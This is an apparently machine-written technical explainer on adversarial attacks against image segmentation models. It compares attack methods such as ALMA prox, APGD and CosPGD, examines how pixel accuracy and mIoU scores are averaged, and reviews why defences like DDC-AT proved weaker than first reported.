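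**Dropping the hardest pixels.** The attack needs only 99% of the labelled pixels to be wrong. If it kept every pixel in the search, the multipliers of the few hardest ones would keep rising, and the attack would enlarge the whole perturbation to flip pixels beyond the 99%. ALMA prox therefore leaves out the pixels with the highest d, and the share it leaves out rises steadily from 0% at the first update to 1% at the last. In a fully labelled Cityscapes image, that is about 10,500 pixels halfway through and 21,000 at the end. The attack reselects these pixels at every update, so a dropped pixel can return.

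Rony and colleagues tested this step separately on DeepLabV3+ and Cityscapes and found that it made the perturbations only slightly smaller. Most of ALMA prox's advantage on that model must therefore come from its other parts.

**Rescaling the constraints.** The attack multiplies every d by a common factor w, which starts at 1 and stays between 0.1 and 1. If fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong, w rises by about 2%, which strengthens the penalties and shifts the attack toward flipping pixels. Otherwise w falls by about 2%, which gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small. About 116 decreases in a row would take w from 1 to 0.1.

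**Shrinking the perturbation.** Gradient descent works for the penalties but poorly for the l-infinity norm, whose gradient would reduce only the largest change and ignore all the others. ALMA prox uses proximal splitting, which alternates between two steps. It first moves the perturbation along the gradient of the penalties to get δ. It then replaces δ with the vector v that minimises

½ ‖v − δ‖² + λ‖v‖∞

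subject to x + v being a valid image. The first term keeps v close to δ, the second makes its largest entry small, and λ is the step size.

Although v has millions of entries, the problem has only one unknown, the largest allowed change β. Once β is fixed, the best v is δ with every entry clipped to between −β and β. For example, if δ = (5, 3, 1) and λ = 2, the best β is 3, which gives v = (3, 3, 1). With λ = 4, the best β is 2, which gives v = (2, 2, 1). In both cases, the total amount clipped equals λ.

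A ternary search finds β. In the example with λ = 2, β must lie between 0 and 5, so the search evaluates the objective a third and two thirds of the way along, getting 9.8 at 1.67 and 8.1 at 3.33. Because the objective is convex, with a single minimum, the best β can't be below 1.67, so the search discards that third of the range. The search needs at most 29 rounds to find β to within 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

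These rounds don't run the model, so they add little to the attack's running time. The search was generally faster and more accurate than three standard iterative methods on random vectors with 262,144 entries. The full attack weights the squared differences based on the recent size of each value's gradient, which scales the gradient step much as Adam does and speeds up convergence.

### How small the perturbations are

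Rony and colleagues also adapted two classification attacks that change the size of the perturbation during the run. FMN, by Maura Pintor and colleagues, lowers its perturbation budget when the attack succeeds and raises it when the attack fails. PDPGD, by Alexander Matyasko and Lap-Pui Chau, uses proximal steps but adjusts the constraint weights together, so that raising one lowers the others.

The table gives the sizes of untargeted perturbations on Cityscapes in units of 1/255. The last column is for a DeepLabV3 model trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that attacks only half of the training samples.

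| Attack | Median, DeepLabV3+ | Mean, DeepLabV3+ | Median, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, η = 0.003 | 6.30 | 7.51 | 16.99 |
| DAG, η = 0.001 | 5.95 | 9.39 | 17.02 |
| FMN | 1.97 | 96.57 | 37.54 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 2.82 | 43.61 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

ALMA prox's results are also much more consistent than DAG's. It succeeded on every image with a perturbation of less than 0.55/255, whereas DAG needed 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of them and 24/255 to succeed on 99%. FMN failed on about 35% of the images, and those failures dominate its mean, although its median is low.

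The search procedure explains most of the gap between DAG and ALMA prox. Both attacks use the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and both reduce the influence of pixels that are already misclassified. But DAG has no way to shrink a perturbation, whereas ALMA prox tries to do so at every update.

### Smallest-perturbation attacks on robust models

ALMA prox is much less reliable on robust models. In Croce and colleagues' test at 32/255, it failed on 77% of the images even with 500 updates per image, while APGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on all of them with 300.

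Rony and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT model with ALMA prox, but Halmosi and colleagues found almost no robustness in models trained this way. The small perturbations ALMA prox found are therefore little evidence of how it performs on a model that resists small changes.

The default settings may explain part of the failure. ALMA prox's step size falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and because of the gradient scaling, a typical update changes a colour value by about that much. If all 500 updates moved a value in the same direction, it would change by roughly 50/255 to 70/255, depending on how the step size falls. To reach 32/255, a value would have to move in nearly the same direction for much of the run, while the proximal step kept pulling it back. These settings suit models that are fooled by perturbations smaller than 1/255. Croce and colleagues used them unchanged, so their result shows that ALMA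 prox is unreliable on robust models by default, but not how well it would do if retuned.

The 99% criterion also doesn't show how close the failed attacks came to meeting it. A single run of ALMA prox searches for the smallest perturbation for each image, while APGD needs a separate run for every budget tested.

In a second comparison, Halmosi and colleagues limited the perturbations from minimal-perturbation attacks to 8/255 and applied them to two DeepLabV3 models they had trained only on attacked images. The table gives the remaining mIoU on Cityscapes, computed for each image and then averaged.

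| Attack | Model trained with PGD | Model trained with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| APGD, Jensen-Shannon | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| APGD, masked cross-entropy | 18.1% | 26.2% |
| PAdam-CE | 20.7% | 23.1% |
| PAdam-Cos | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| ALMA prox, limited | 30.9% | 30.5% |
| PDPGD, limited | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| DAG, limited | 33.5% | 32.8% |

The minimal-perturbation attacks do almost no damage here, but the test puts them at a disadvantage. If an attack needs 24/255 to succeed, shrinking its perturbation to 8/255 produces an image that the attack never optimised. Radius reduction also shrinks oversized perturbations to the budget, but it then uses 40% of its updates to optimise them within that budget. A fairer test would also optimise ALMA prox's perturbations further after shrinking them.

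PAdam-CE uses plain cross-entropy, the weakest loss when every attack has the same optimiser, and only 200 updates. On the SegPGD-trained model, it still did more damage than 300 updates of APGD with either of the better losses, but on the PGD-trained model it did less than both. A ranking of losses obtained with APGD may therefore not hold for another optimiser, and the better optimiser may depend on the model.

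### The CosPGD discrepancy

Croce and colleagues report a score of 56.6% for CosPGD on the robust UPerNet model at 12/255, while Matyasko and colleagues report 34.6%. The two scores appear to come from the same test, but one has to rule out a difference in the model or the images before attributing the gap to the attack.

Matyasko and colleagues almost certainly tested the same model as Croce and colleagues. They describe it as the adversarially trained UPerNet from Croce and colleagues' paper, with the same ConvNeXt-T backbone, and both groups report a clean pixel accuracy of 92.7%. Matyasko and colleagues list a clean mIoU of 75.2%, and the 75.9% in Croce and colleagues' comparison of attacks is probably a copying error. That figure belongs to a version trained with two attack steps instead of five, and elsewhere Croce and colleagues give 75.2% for this model, with identical scores under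 attack.

The images also appear to match, since Matyasko and colleagues say they follow Croce and colleagues in evaluating on the central crop.

The results for the Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy losses also suggest that both groups used the same model and crops. Both ran these losses with APGD, radius reduction and 300 updates, and across three budgets their pixel accuracies and mIoU scores differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. All twelve numbers would be unlikely to match so closely if the models or crops were different. Neither paper states explicitly that the weights and crops are identical, but a difference in either is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points.

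The same pattern appears on two robust models for ADE20K. Each cell lists the pixel accuracy at 12/255, first from Croce and colleagues and then from Matyasko and colleagues.

| Model | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC | 56.6%, 34.6% | 45.3%, 35.9% | 38.6%, 38.4% | 31.5%, 31.5% |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 19.5%, 3.9% | 5.5%, 5.3% | 5.2%, 4.8% | 3.7%, 3.4% |
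| Segmenter, ADE20K | 25.6%, 9.6% | 17.4%, 10.4% | 11.2%, 10.7% | 10.5%, 9.8% |

On all three models, CosPGD was weaker than SegPGD in the earlier experiments and stronger in the later ones. The later result matches that of Agnihotri and colleagues, who had found CosPGD to be more effective. The reversal is clearest at this large budget. At 4/255, the two attacks differ by at most 0.2 points in the later experiments, and CosPGD is never stronger.

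Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain PGD and a constant budget. At 12/255, they used a fixed step size of 0.006 (about 1.5/255), extrapolated from tests at smaller budgets. Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss with APGD and radius reduction. SegPGD's scores show the effect of this change better than CosPGD's, because SegPGD's formula has no known difference between the two papers. SegPGD gained 9.4 points on the Pascal VOC model and 7.0 on Segmenter.

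On the ADE20K UPerNet model, however, SegPGD gained only 0.2 points while CosPGD gained 15.6. The procedure alone could explain this difference only if the two losses respond to it very differently. The sigmoid in Croce and colleagues' version of CosPGD is a plausible second cause. Separating the causes would require running both versions of the CosPGD formula with both procedures.

The choice of procedure and formula changes the main result of the earlier comparison. Croce and colleagues report that their combination of three attacks lowers pixel accuracy by up to 28.5 points more than CosPGD. This largest gap is on the Pascal VOC model at 12/255, where the combination left 28.1% pixel accuracy. The gap shrinks to 6.5 points against the later CosPGD score, and the combination uses three times as many updates.

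## How pixel errors are averaged into a score

Attacking the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC produces about 500 million pixel predictions, which researchers reduce to one or two percentages. The same predictions can make a model look fairly robust or almost defenceless, depending on how they are averaged.

### Pooled and image-wise averages

The common scores all start from three counts for each class c in each image n:

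- TP (true positives) are pixels of class c that the model labels as c.
- FN (false negatives) are pixels of class c that the model labels as something else.
- FP (false positives) are pixels of other classes that the model labels as c.

With N images and C classes, the scores are

pixel accuracy = Σₙ Σ_c TP_cn / (number of labelled pixels)

CmIoU = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σₙ TP_cn / Σₙ (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

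NmIoU = (1/(N·C)) · Σₙ Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

CmIoU pools the counts over all images before dividing, while NmIoU divides within each image and then averages the results. The two names come from Halmosi and colleagues. In papers, "mIoU" without further explanation usually means CmIoU.

Suppose a dataset has two images of 350,000 pixels each. One contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and the other a bird of 100 pixels. An attack leaves 9,000 pixels of the large bird correct and erases the small one, without creating any false bird pixels. The pooled IoU of the bird class is 9,000 / 10,100 = 0.89. The image-wise average is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. The table compares this attack with one that erases the large bird and leaves the small one intact.

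| Outcome | Pixel accuracy | Bird IoU, pooled | Bird IoU, image-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird erased, large bird 90% correct | 99.8% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Large bird erased, small bird intact | 98.6% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Pixel accuracy hardly changes when either bird is lost. The pooled IoU depends almost entirely on the large bird, while the image-wise average gives both birds the same weight. A drawback of NmIoU is that it gives more weight to classes that appear in more images. On Pascal VOC, background appears in nearly every image, so it can make up half of an image's score, whereas in CmIoU it is one of 21 classes.

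### Classes that are absent from an image

Most Pascal VOC photographs contain only a few of the 21 classes. If a class is in neither the true map nor the model's output, its IoU in that image is 0/0, which the NmIoU formula does not cover. The problem also arises without attacks. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which proposes finer-grained versions of mIoU, has an appendix on such "NULL" values.

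The choice of averaging rule matters a lot under attack. Suppose an image contains background with an IoU of 0.95 and a bird with an IoU of 0.85, and the attack makes the model label a few stray pixels as cat, chair and train.

| Rule | Score of the image |
|---|---|
| Count undefined classes as 0 | 9% |
| Count undefined classes as 1 | 85% |
| Average only over classes in the true map | 90% |
| Average over classes in the true map or the model's output | 36% |

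The published scores of Halmosi and colleagues narrow down which rule they used for undefined classes. Their normally trained PSPNet has an NmIoU of 70.70% on clean Pascal VOC images. If undefined classes counted as 0, the average image would need to contain about 15 classes for the score to be that high. Under attack, the same model's NmIoU is 0.00%. If undefined classes counted as 1, the model would have to predict every absent class somewhere in practically every attacked image for the score to be that low.

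A simple inequality helps to separate the last two rules. A class's union (TP + FP + FN) can't be larger than the image, so its IoU is at least its correct pixels divided by all pixels. Adding this up over the classes gives

mIoU of an image ≥ pixel accuracy / number of classes averaged

For the robust UPerNet model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, Halmosi and colleagues report an NmIoU of 13.20% at 8/255. The model's pixel accuracy at that budget is about 70%. Croce and colleagues measured 71.7% on their crops, and Halmosi and colleagues measured 70.57% for a larger version of the model. If every image's average covered five classes or fewer, NmIoU would be at least 14%. Many images must therefore average over more than five classes, which is more than a typical Pascal VOC photograph contains. The code most likely includes every class the model predicts in an image, even at a single pixel.

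### Size bias

Halmosi and colleagues introduced NmIoU because they suspected that robust models protect large objects but not small ones. Their main evidence compares adversarially trained models on Pascal VOC. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under their ten attacks at 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy on object pixels | CmIoU | NmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, trained only on SegPGD images | 38.46%, 9.06% | 23.27%, 5.88% | 36.10%, 13.31% |
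| UPerNet of Croce and colleagues | 86.39%, 52.99% | 72.09%, 32.79% | 74.07%, 13.20% |

Under attack, the two models have almost the same NmIoU, but the UPerNet model's CmIoU is more than five times as high. Halmosi and colleagues also plotted the mIoU of each image. The distribution for a slightly larger UPerNet model looks much like the one for PSPNet, although the CmIoU values again differ widely. They attribute the difference in CmIoU to size bias. The attack deletes small objects, which gives many images low scores, but a few well-preserved large objects keep CmIoU up. Their example segmentations, in which small birds vanish and a large one partly survives, fit this explanation.

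The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of size bias than the pictures, because stray classes can also cause a gap. In the example with cat, chair and train, a few stray pixels cut the image's score from 90% to 36% without erasing any object. CmIoU adds those pixels to the counts for the whole dataset, where they have little effect. The inequality above suggests that stray classes are common in the attacked UPerNet outputs, so they probably account for part of the fall in NmIoU from 74.07% to 13.20%. Plotting the share of each object's pixels that are still classified correctly after the attack against the object's size would test for size bias directly.

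Although the two models have similar NmIoU values under attack, the UPerNet model still labels 53% of the object pixels correctly, and PSPNet only 9%. PSPNet gets much of its NmIoU from background. A model that labelled every pixel as background would have a CmIoU of about 3.5% on Pascal VOC, since it would score 74% on one class and 0 on the other 20. Its NmIoU would be around 37% on images with one object class, roughly what this PSPNet scores on clean images.

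Even without an attack, a normally trained PSPNet has a CmIoU of 66.28% and an NmIoU of 52.57% on Cityscapes. A low NmIoU under attack is therefore a sign of size bias only if the gap to CmIoU is wider than before the attack.

### What background pixels contribute

Because background fills 74% of the Pascal VOC validation pixels, Halmosi and colleagues computed every score twice, once on all pixels and once without the pixels whose true class is background. The table gives both scores for two PSPNet models, first on all pixels and then on object pixels only.

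| PSPNet model | Pixel accuracy | CmIoU | NmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained, no attack | 91.85%, 87.63% | 68.87%, 78.84% | 70.70%, 43.41% |
| Trained only on PGD images, no attack | 79.26%, 40.59% | 24.31%, 25.10% | 37.01%, 14.50% |
| Trained only on PGD images, attacked | 39.25%, 8.15% | 5.37%, 4.50% | 11.35%, 3.14% |

Almost all the pixels that the adversarially trained PSPNet gets right under attack are background, as with the DeepLabV3 model trained the same way. It gets 39.25% of all pixels right but only 8.15% of object pixels, so it must get about half of the background pixels right. It also misses most object pixels before any attack. The better UPerNet models are less affected. Under attack, the one with the larger backbone still gets 70.57% of all pixels and 55.50% of object pixels right.

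Discarding background pixels can raise CmIoU while lowering pixel accuracy. The normally trained model's CmIoU rises ten points because its false positives on background pixels no longer count. For example, if it labels a few background pixels around a dog as dog, they lower the dog class's IoU on the full image but are excluded from the object-only score.

The fall in NmIoU from 70.70% to 43.41% is probably an artefact. The normally trained model gets 87.63% of the object pixels right, and 43.41% is almost exactly half of that. This would happen if background were still included in the average with an IoU of 0, since an image with one object class would then lose half its score. Halmosi and colleagues state that they leave out the IoU of background. But if the code averages over every class in the model's output, background is included again as soon as the model labels one object pixel as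 background. The pixel accuracies don't have this problem and are enough to show that object pixels are more vulnerable.

### Does mIoU favour small regions or large ones?

Rony and colleagues object that mIoU is biased towards small regions, while Halmosi and colleagues object that CmIoU is insensitive to small objects. Both can be right, because the first objection is about weight between classes and the second is about weight within a class.

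CmIoU counts every class equally, so a pixel has more weight in a class with few pixels. Within a class, every pixel has about the same weight, so a traffic light that fills 5,000 pixels counts about 50 times as much as a distant one that fills 100. A small object can therefore have a large influence on the score if its class is rare, but almost none if its class also includes large objects, as with the two birds.

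Each score suits a different question:

- **How many predictions can the attacker change?** Pixel accuracy answers this, as does APSR.
- **How much of each class does the model still find across the dataset?** CmIoU answers this, and a table of IoU by class answers it better.
- **How bad is the segmentation of a typical image?** NmIoU comes closest, provided that the paper states its rule for absent classes.

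None of these scores measures whether the model still finds each pedestrian, which would require counting objects instead of pixels. Cityscapes allows such a count because its annotations separate individual people and cars.

### Why an attack can't minimise CmIoU directly

Pixel accuracy is an average over images, so an attacker who lowers it in one image lowers the total by a known amount. With CmIoU, the effect of attacking one image depends on the predictions for all the others. Suppose an attack adds 3,000 false bird pixels to the image with the small bird and leaves that bird's correct pixels unchanged. If the large bird in the other image keeps its 9,000 correct pixels, the pooled IoU falls from 0.90 to 0.69. If another attack has already erased the large bird, the IoU falls only from 0.010 to 0.008. Minimising CmIoU exactly would therefore require optimising the perturbations of all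 images together.

Croce and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that splits into separate images. With counts pooled over the dataset, dropping the false positives from the denominator can only raise a class's IoU:

IoU_c = TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c) ≤ TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c) = TP_c / N_c

where N_c is the number of pixels whose true class is c. The right-hand side is the accuracy on that class. Averaging over classes and writing TP_c as a sum over images gives

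CmIoU ≤ (1/C) · Σ_c TP_c / N_c = Σₙ Σ_c TP_cn / (C · N_c)

The last expression is called class-balanced accuracy. Each correct pixel of class c adds the fixed amount 1 / (C · N_c), regardless of the other images, so an attack can work on one image at a time. The count of correct pixels has no useful gradient, so the class-balanced attack loss replaces it with masked cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues take N_c from the training set so that the attack uses no information about the test set.

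If an attack drives the bound to zero, CmIoU must be zero too. Otherwise, the bound can understate the damage because it ignores false positives. For example, if a "train" class has 10,000 pixels and the model labels 9,000 of them correctly, an attack that makes the model label 1,000 road pixels as train lowers the class's IoU from 0.90 to 0.82. If the model labels those road pixels as building instead, a class with perhaps 10 million pixels, building's IoU barely changes. The bound falls by the same small amount in both cases. An attack that also directed its errors towards rare classes might lower CmIoU further than the class-balanced loss does.

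### Choosing the worst attack for each image

An attack ensemble runs several attacks on every image and keeps the most damaging result. For pixel accuracy, this is the result of the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy on that image. Image-wise scores are equally simple to handle. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, took each test image's lowest score under any attack and averaged these minimums.

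For CmIoU, the same method can pick the wrong attack. Suppose attack A makes the model miss all 100 pixels of the small bird, while attack B leaves 50 of them correctly labeled but makes the model label 3,000 background pixels as bird. A lowers the image's mIoU over bird and background slightly more, to 0.500 against 0.504 for B. But B's false positives lower the bird class's pooled IoU to 0.69, against 0.89 with A.

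Finding the truly worst combination would mean trying every assignment of attacks to images. With three attacks and 1,449 images, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ assignments, a number with 692 digits. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Assign to every image the single attack that gives the lowest CmIoU on the whole dataset.
2. Put the images in random order.
3. For each image in turn, check whether switching to another attack would lower CmIoU, and switch if so.
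4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually ends after 5 to 10 rounds. It takes almost no time compared with the attacks because it needs only the TP, FP and FN counts of each image under each attack. It may stop at a combination that no single switch can improve even though a better one exists, but it starts from the best single attack, so it can never end up worse than that. On the robust UPerNet model at 8/255, the best single attack reduced CmIoU to 38.4% and the greedy combination reduced it to 34.6%.

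Halmosi and colleagues instead pick the attack with the lowest image-wise mIoU, even when they report CmIoU. In two cases on Pascal VOC, their ensemble of ten attacks appears weaker than one of its own members. For a DeepLabV3 model trained only on SegPGD images, the ensemble's CmIoU is 6.20%, while a single attack reached 6.15%. For the PSPNet trained only on PGD images, the figures are 5.37% and 5.34%. These small differences confirm that this selection doesn't find the lowest CmIoU. The greedy search could lower some of their CmIoU scores with almost no extra computation.

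### Scaling, cropping and tiling

Scores from different papers may also differ because the researchers prepared the images differently. The main protocols for Pascal VOC are listed below, including that of Xu and colleagues, who developed DDC-AT:

| Evaluation | Image preparation | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Gu and colleagues | Overlapping tiles, each attacked separately | CmIoU |
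| Croce and colleagues | Scaled to 512 by 512, central crop of 473 by 473 | Pixel accuracy, CmIoU |
| Rony and colleagues | Whole image, shorter side scaled to 512 | APSR, perturbation size |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Whole image, one side scaled to 512 | Pixel accuracy, CmIoU, NmIoU |

These choices can matter more than the choice of attack. For the PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, Croce and colleagues report an mIoU of 76.0% on clean images, while Halmosi and colleagues report a CmIoU of 67.53%. Both appear to have used the published model, so most of the 8.5-point gap probably comes from image preparation, possibly because the 473-by-473-pixel crops match the size such models usually train on.

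The evaluations of Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues also segment a mirrored copy of each clean image, flip the result back and average it with the original prediction. Halmosi and colleagues note that this raises the clean scores considerably. Attacked images don't get the same treatment, so part of the reported drop under attack isn't due to the attack.

Scaling a 4:3 photograph to a square squeezes everything in it by a quarter. The usual protocol also scales the finished segmentation back to the original image size before scoring it. Rony and colleagues skip this step and report only marginal differences. Halmosi and colleagues write in their main text that they scaled the longer side of each Pascal VOC image to 512 pixels, but in their supplement they write that they scaled the shorter side. For a 4:3 photograph, scaling the shorter side to 512 gives 1.8 times as many pixels.

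Papers also differ in which pixels they attack and score. When Croce and colleagues included background in the statistics for their normally trained ADE20K model, its pixel accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.5% and its mIoU from 43.8% to 41.1%. On Pascal VOC, Halmosi and colleagues included background pixels in their fixed-budget attacks but masked them out for minimal-perturbation attacks such as ALMA prox. The masked attacks look weaker than they are because about three quarters of the pixels counted in the all-pixel scores are background, which these attacks were not optimized to change.

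Running every model through one pipeline removes many of these differences. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does this with untargeted PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on ADE20K, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. Researchers still have to choose which average to report. In 2026 attack papers, Matyasko and colleagues report pixel accuracy and mIoU, while Song and colleagues rely on mIoU.

That choice would matter less if researchers published the TP, FP and FN counts for each class and image. For the Pascal VOC validation set, that is about 91,000 numbers per attack. Without repeating the attacks, anyone could then compute all three scores, apply a different rule for absent classes, or rerun the greedy search.

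## Why reported robustness fell when attacks got stronger

Several segmentation models looked robust when their developers tested them, but the same models scored close to zero when other researchers attacked them again. The later attacks found perturbations that the earlier ones had missed.

### What a failed attack shows

A model's worst-case accuracy on an image x is

worst-case accuracy = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the pixel accuracy on x + δ

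No one can compute this minimum exactly for a large network. An attack tries a few hundred perturbations and returns the most damaging one. The model's accuracy on that perturbed image can't be lower than the minimum, so the attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. Together,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

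If an attack leaves 60% of the pixels correct, the model's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If another attack on the same model leaves 5%, the worst case is at most 5%, and the first attack was weak. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the perturbed image, but a failed attack doesn't prove the model is robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

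Accuracy under attack at one budget is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at any larger budget, because the larger budget allows all the same perturbations. For example, every perturbation that fits within 0.5/255 fits within 1/255.

### Early results for ordinary models

Anurag Arnab, Ondrej Miksik and Philip Torr tested ordinary models with FGSM and an iterative version of it in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Rony and colleagues cite the resulting mIoU as about 50% at 1/255. They used ALMA prox to reduce the mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes to 2.1% at 0.55/255. A limit of 1/255 also allows these smaller perturbations, so that model's worst-case mIoU at 1/255 is at most 2.1%.

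The two figures come from different networks, but Rony and colleagues also ran iterative FGSM on the same DeepLabV3+, with 20 steps at each of 13 budgets. The table gives the median size, in units of 1/255, of the untargeted perturbation that made the network misclassify 99% of the pixels.

| Attack | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 146.32 | 255.00 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 |

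Iterative FGSM failed on at least half of the Cityscapes images, even when it was allowed to change each pixel value by almost the full colour scale. Changes that large could turn the street scene into almost any other picture, so these failures can't be due to the model's robustness.

Perturbations smaller than one 8-bit colour step turned out to be enough to fool ordinary segmentation models. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks that maximised the average cross-entropy had led people to believe that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers. This was an easy mistake to make because changing two million predictions is a harder optimisation problem than changing one, but an attack can fail to find a perturbation that exists.

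### DDC-AT and the SEA ensemble

Xiaogang Xu, Hengshuang Zhao and Jiaya Jia (2021) proposed one of the first defences designed for segmentation, in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, DDC-AT, uses additional network branches to process attacked pixels during training, and half of each training batch is attacked images. They published the weights, so other groups could attack the same models.

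Croce and colleagues tested DDC-AT with the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which combines their three attacks. Each attack runs once for 300 updates, using the Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy or class-balanced loss, and SEA keeps the most damaging result. The table gives the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT PSPNet on Pascal VOC under attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 92.8%.

| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | SEA |
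|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4/255 | 6.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still indicates some robustness at 2/255, while SEA shows none. This overstates the difference, since a model with 3.9% pixel accuracy and 2.2% mIoU has already failed. Running any one of these attacks for 300 updates would have refuted the claim that DDC-AT is robust.

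The ensemble matters more on models that resist attacks. On the robust UPerNet model at 12/255, masked cross-entropy alone reduces pixel accuracy to 31.5%. Adding the Jensen-Shannon run lowers it to 29.4%, and adding the class-balanced run lowers it to 28.1%.

DDC-AT does improve robustness somewhat at very small budgets. With ALMA prox, Rony and colleagues needed a median perturbation of 0.78/255 to attack a DDC-AT DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC and 0.81/255 on Cityscapes, two to three times the values for the ordinary DeepLabV3+. Halmosi and colleagues similarly found that ordinary models resisted perturbations up to about 0.25/255 and DDC-AT models up to about 0.5/255. They consider the gain practically insignificant because both thresholds are below one 8-bit colour step.

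Matyasko and colleagues still used DDC-AT in 2026 as the strongest robust model in their Cityscapes tests. Croce and colleagues trained their robust models only on Pascal VOC and ADE20K, so there are few alternatives for Cityscapes. Halmosi and colleagues trained Cityscapes models that classify about half or more of the pixels correctly under attack at 8/255, but their mIoU is only 31% to 35% even without an attack.

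### Training on half clean, half attacked images

Halmosi and colleagues asked whether DDC-AT's failure was typical. Their battery has ten attacks:

- PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos
- four APGD attacks from an earlier version of SEA, each with a different loss
- ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes, with the perturbations clipped to 8/255

They applied it to 12 models trained on half clean and half attacked images. The models cover DDC-AT, PGD training and SegPGD training, each with two architectures and two datasets. Under attack at 8/255, no model had pixel accuracy above 0.51% or pooled mIoU above 0.06%.

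Gu and colleagues reported that a PSPNet trained with seven-step SegPGD kept an mIoU of 17.0% on Pascal VOC at 8/255. They tested it with 100 updates of SegPGD, the same attack they used in training. They did not publish the weights, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own version with the public code, and it kept an mIoU of 0.02%. The two figures therefore come from separately trained models.

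However, their version doesn't seem to match the original model. Its mIoU on clean images is 51.6%, compared with the 74.5% reported for the original. Differences in image preparation probably explain only part of this gap, since the DDC-AT PSPNet lost about 8 points between similar protocols. Halmosi and colleagues also appear to have trained with three attack steps, since they describe the configuration as identical to that of their PGD models. Their result shows that the training recipe can produce a model with no robustness, but not how the original model would have scored.

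The share of attacked images in training matters, since the same architectures kept far more pixels correct when Halmosi and colleagues trained them only on attacked images. But it can't be the only cause of failure, because Croce and colleagues also trained a UPerNet model for ADE20K only on attacked images, using a two-step attack and an ordinary backbone, and its pixel accuracy fell to 0.4% at 4/255. A plausible explanation for both failures is that a model can learn to resist the weak perturbations of a short training attack without resisting stronger ones.

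Halmosi and colleagues suspected a problem because the published defences reduced accuracy on clean images so little. Adversarial training that makes image classifiers robust usually lowers their clean accuracy. On clean Pascal VOC images, the ordinary PSPNet scored 91.9%, the DDC-AT version 91.4%, and the version trained only on PGD images 79.3%. High clean accuracy is a reason to test a defence harder, but it doesn't prove that the defence fails.

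### Why no single attack is enough

The attacks in the battery differ greatly in strength, and their ranking by strength changes from model to model. The table shows the image-wise mIoU of three DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes at 8/255. The "SegPGD, half" model was trained on half clean and half SegPGD images.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | SegPGD, half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.18% | 49.63% | 45.91% |
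| DAG, η = 0.001, clipped | 5.48% | 45.29% | 27.67% |
| PDPGD, clipped | 1.48% | 11.22% | 1.75% |
| ALMA prox, clipped | 1.87% | 1.35% | 1.37% |
| APGD, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67% | 0.74% | 1.12% |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39% | 1.09% | 0.85% |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.43% |
| All ten attacks | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Under clipped DAG, DDC-AT keeps nine tenths of its score while the ordinary model loses nine tenths, so someone who tested only with this attack would conclude that the defence works. Clipping puts DAG at a disadvantage, but the result shows that a weak attack can make one model look much more robust than another when neither is robust.

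PAdam-Cos is the strongest single attack on all three ordinary models. On the DeepLabV3 trained only on PGD images, it ranks sixth, and APGD with the Jensen-Shannon loss is the strongest. A researcher who chose an attack by its success on ordinary models would therefore overestimate the robustness of the PGD-trained model.

Different attacks also succeed on different images. The best single attack on the robust UPerNet model for Pascal VOC left 57.4% of object pixels correctly classified. Choosing the most damaging of the ten attacks for each image reduced this to 53.0%.

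### PIR-AT and the dispute over it

The robust UPerNet model is the main exception to the collapse in scores. Croce and colleagues call their training method PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training). It starts with a robust ImageNet backbone and random weights in the rest of the network, then trains the whole model only on attacked segmentation images.

The ordinary ConvNeXt-T backbone classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack, but none under attack at 4/255. The robust version classifies 72.7% correctly without an attack and 49.5% at 4/255. Its features already change less under attack, so the segmentation model doesn't have to learn this stability from a much smaller dataset.

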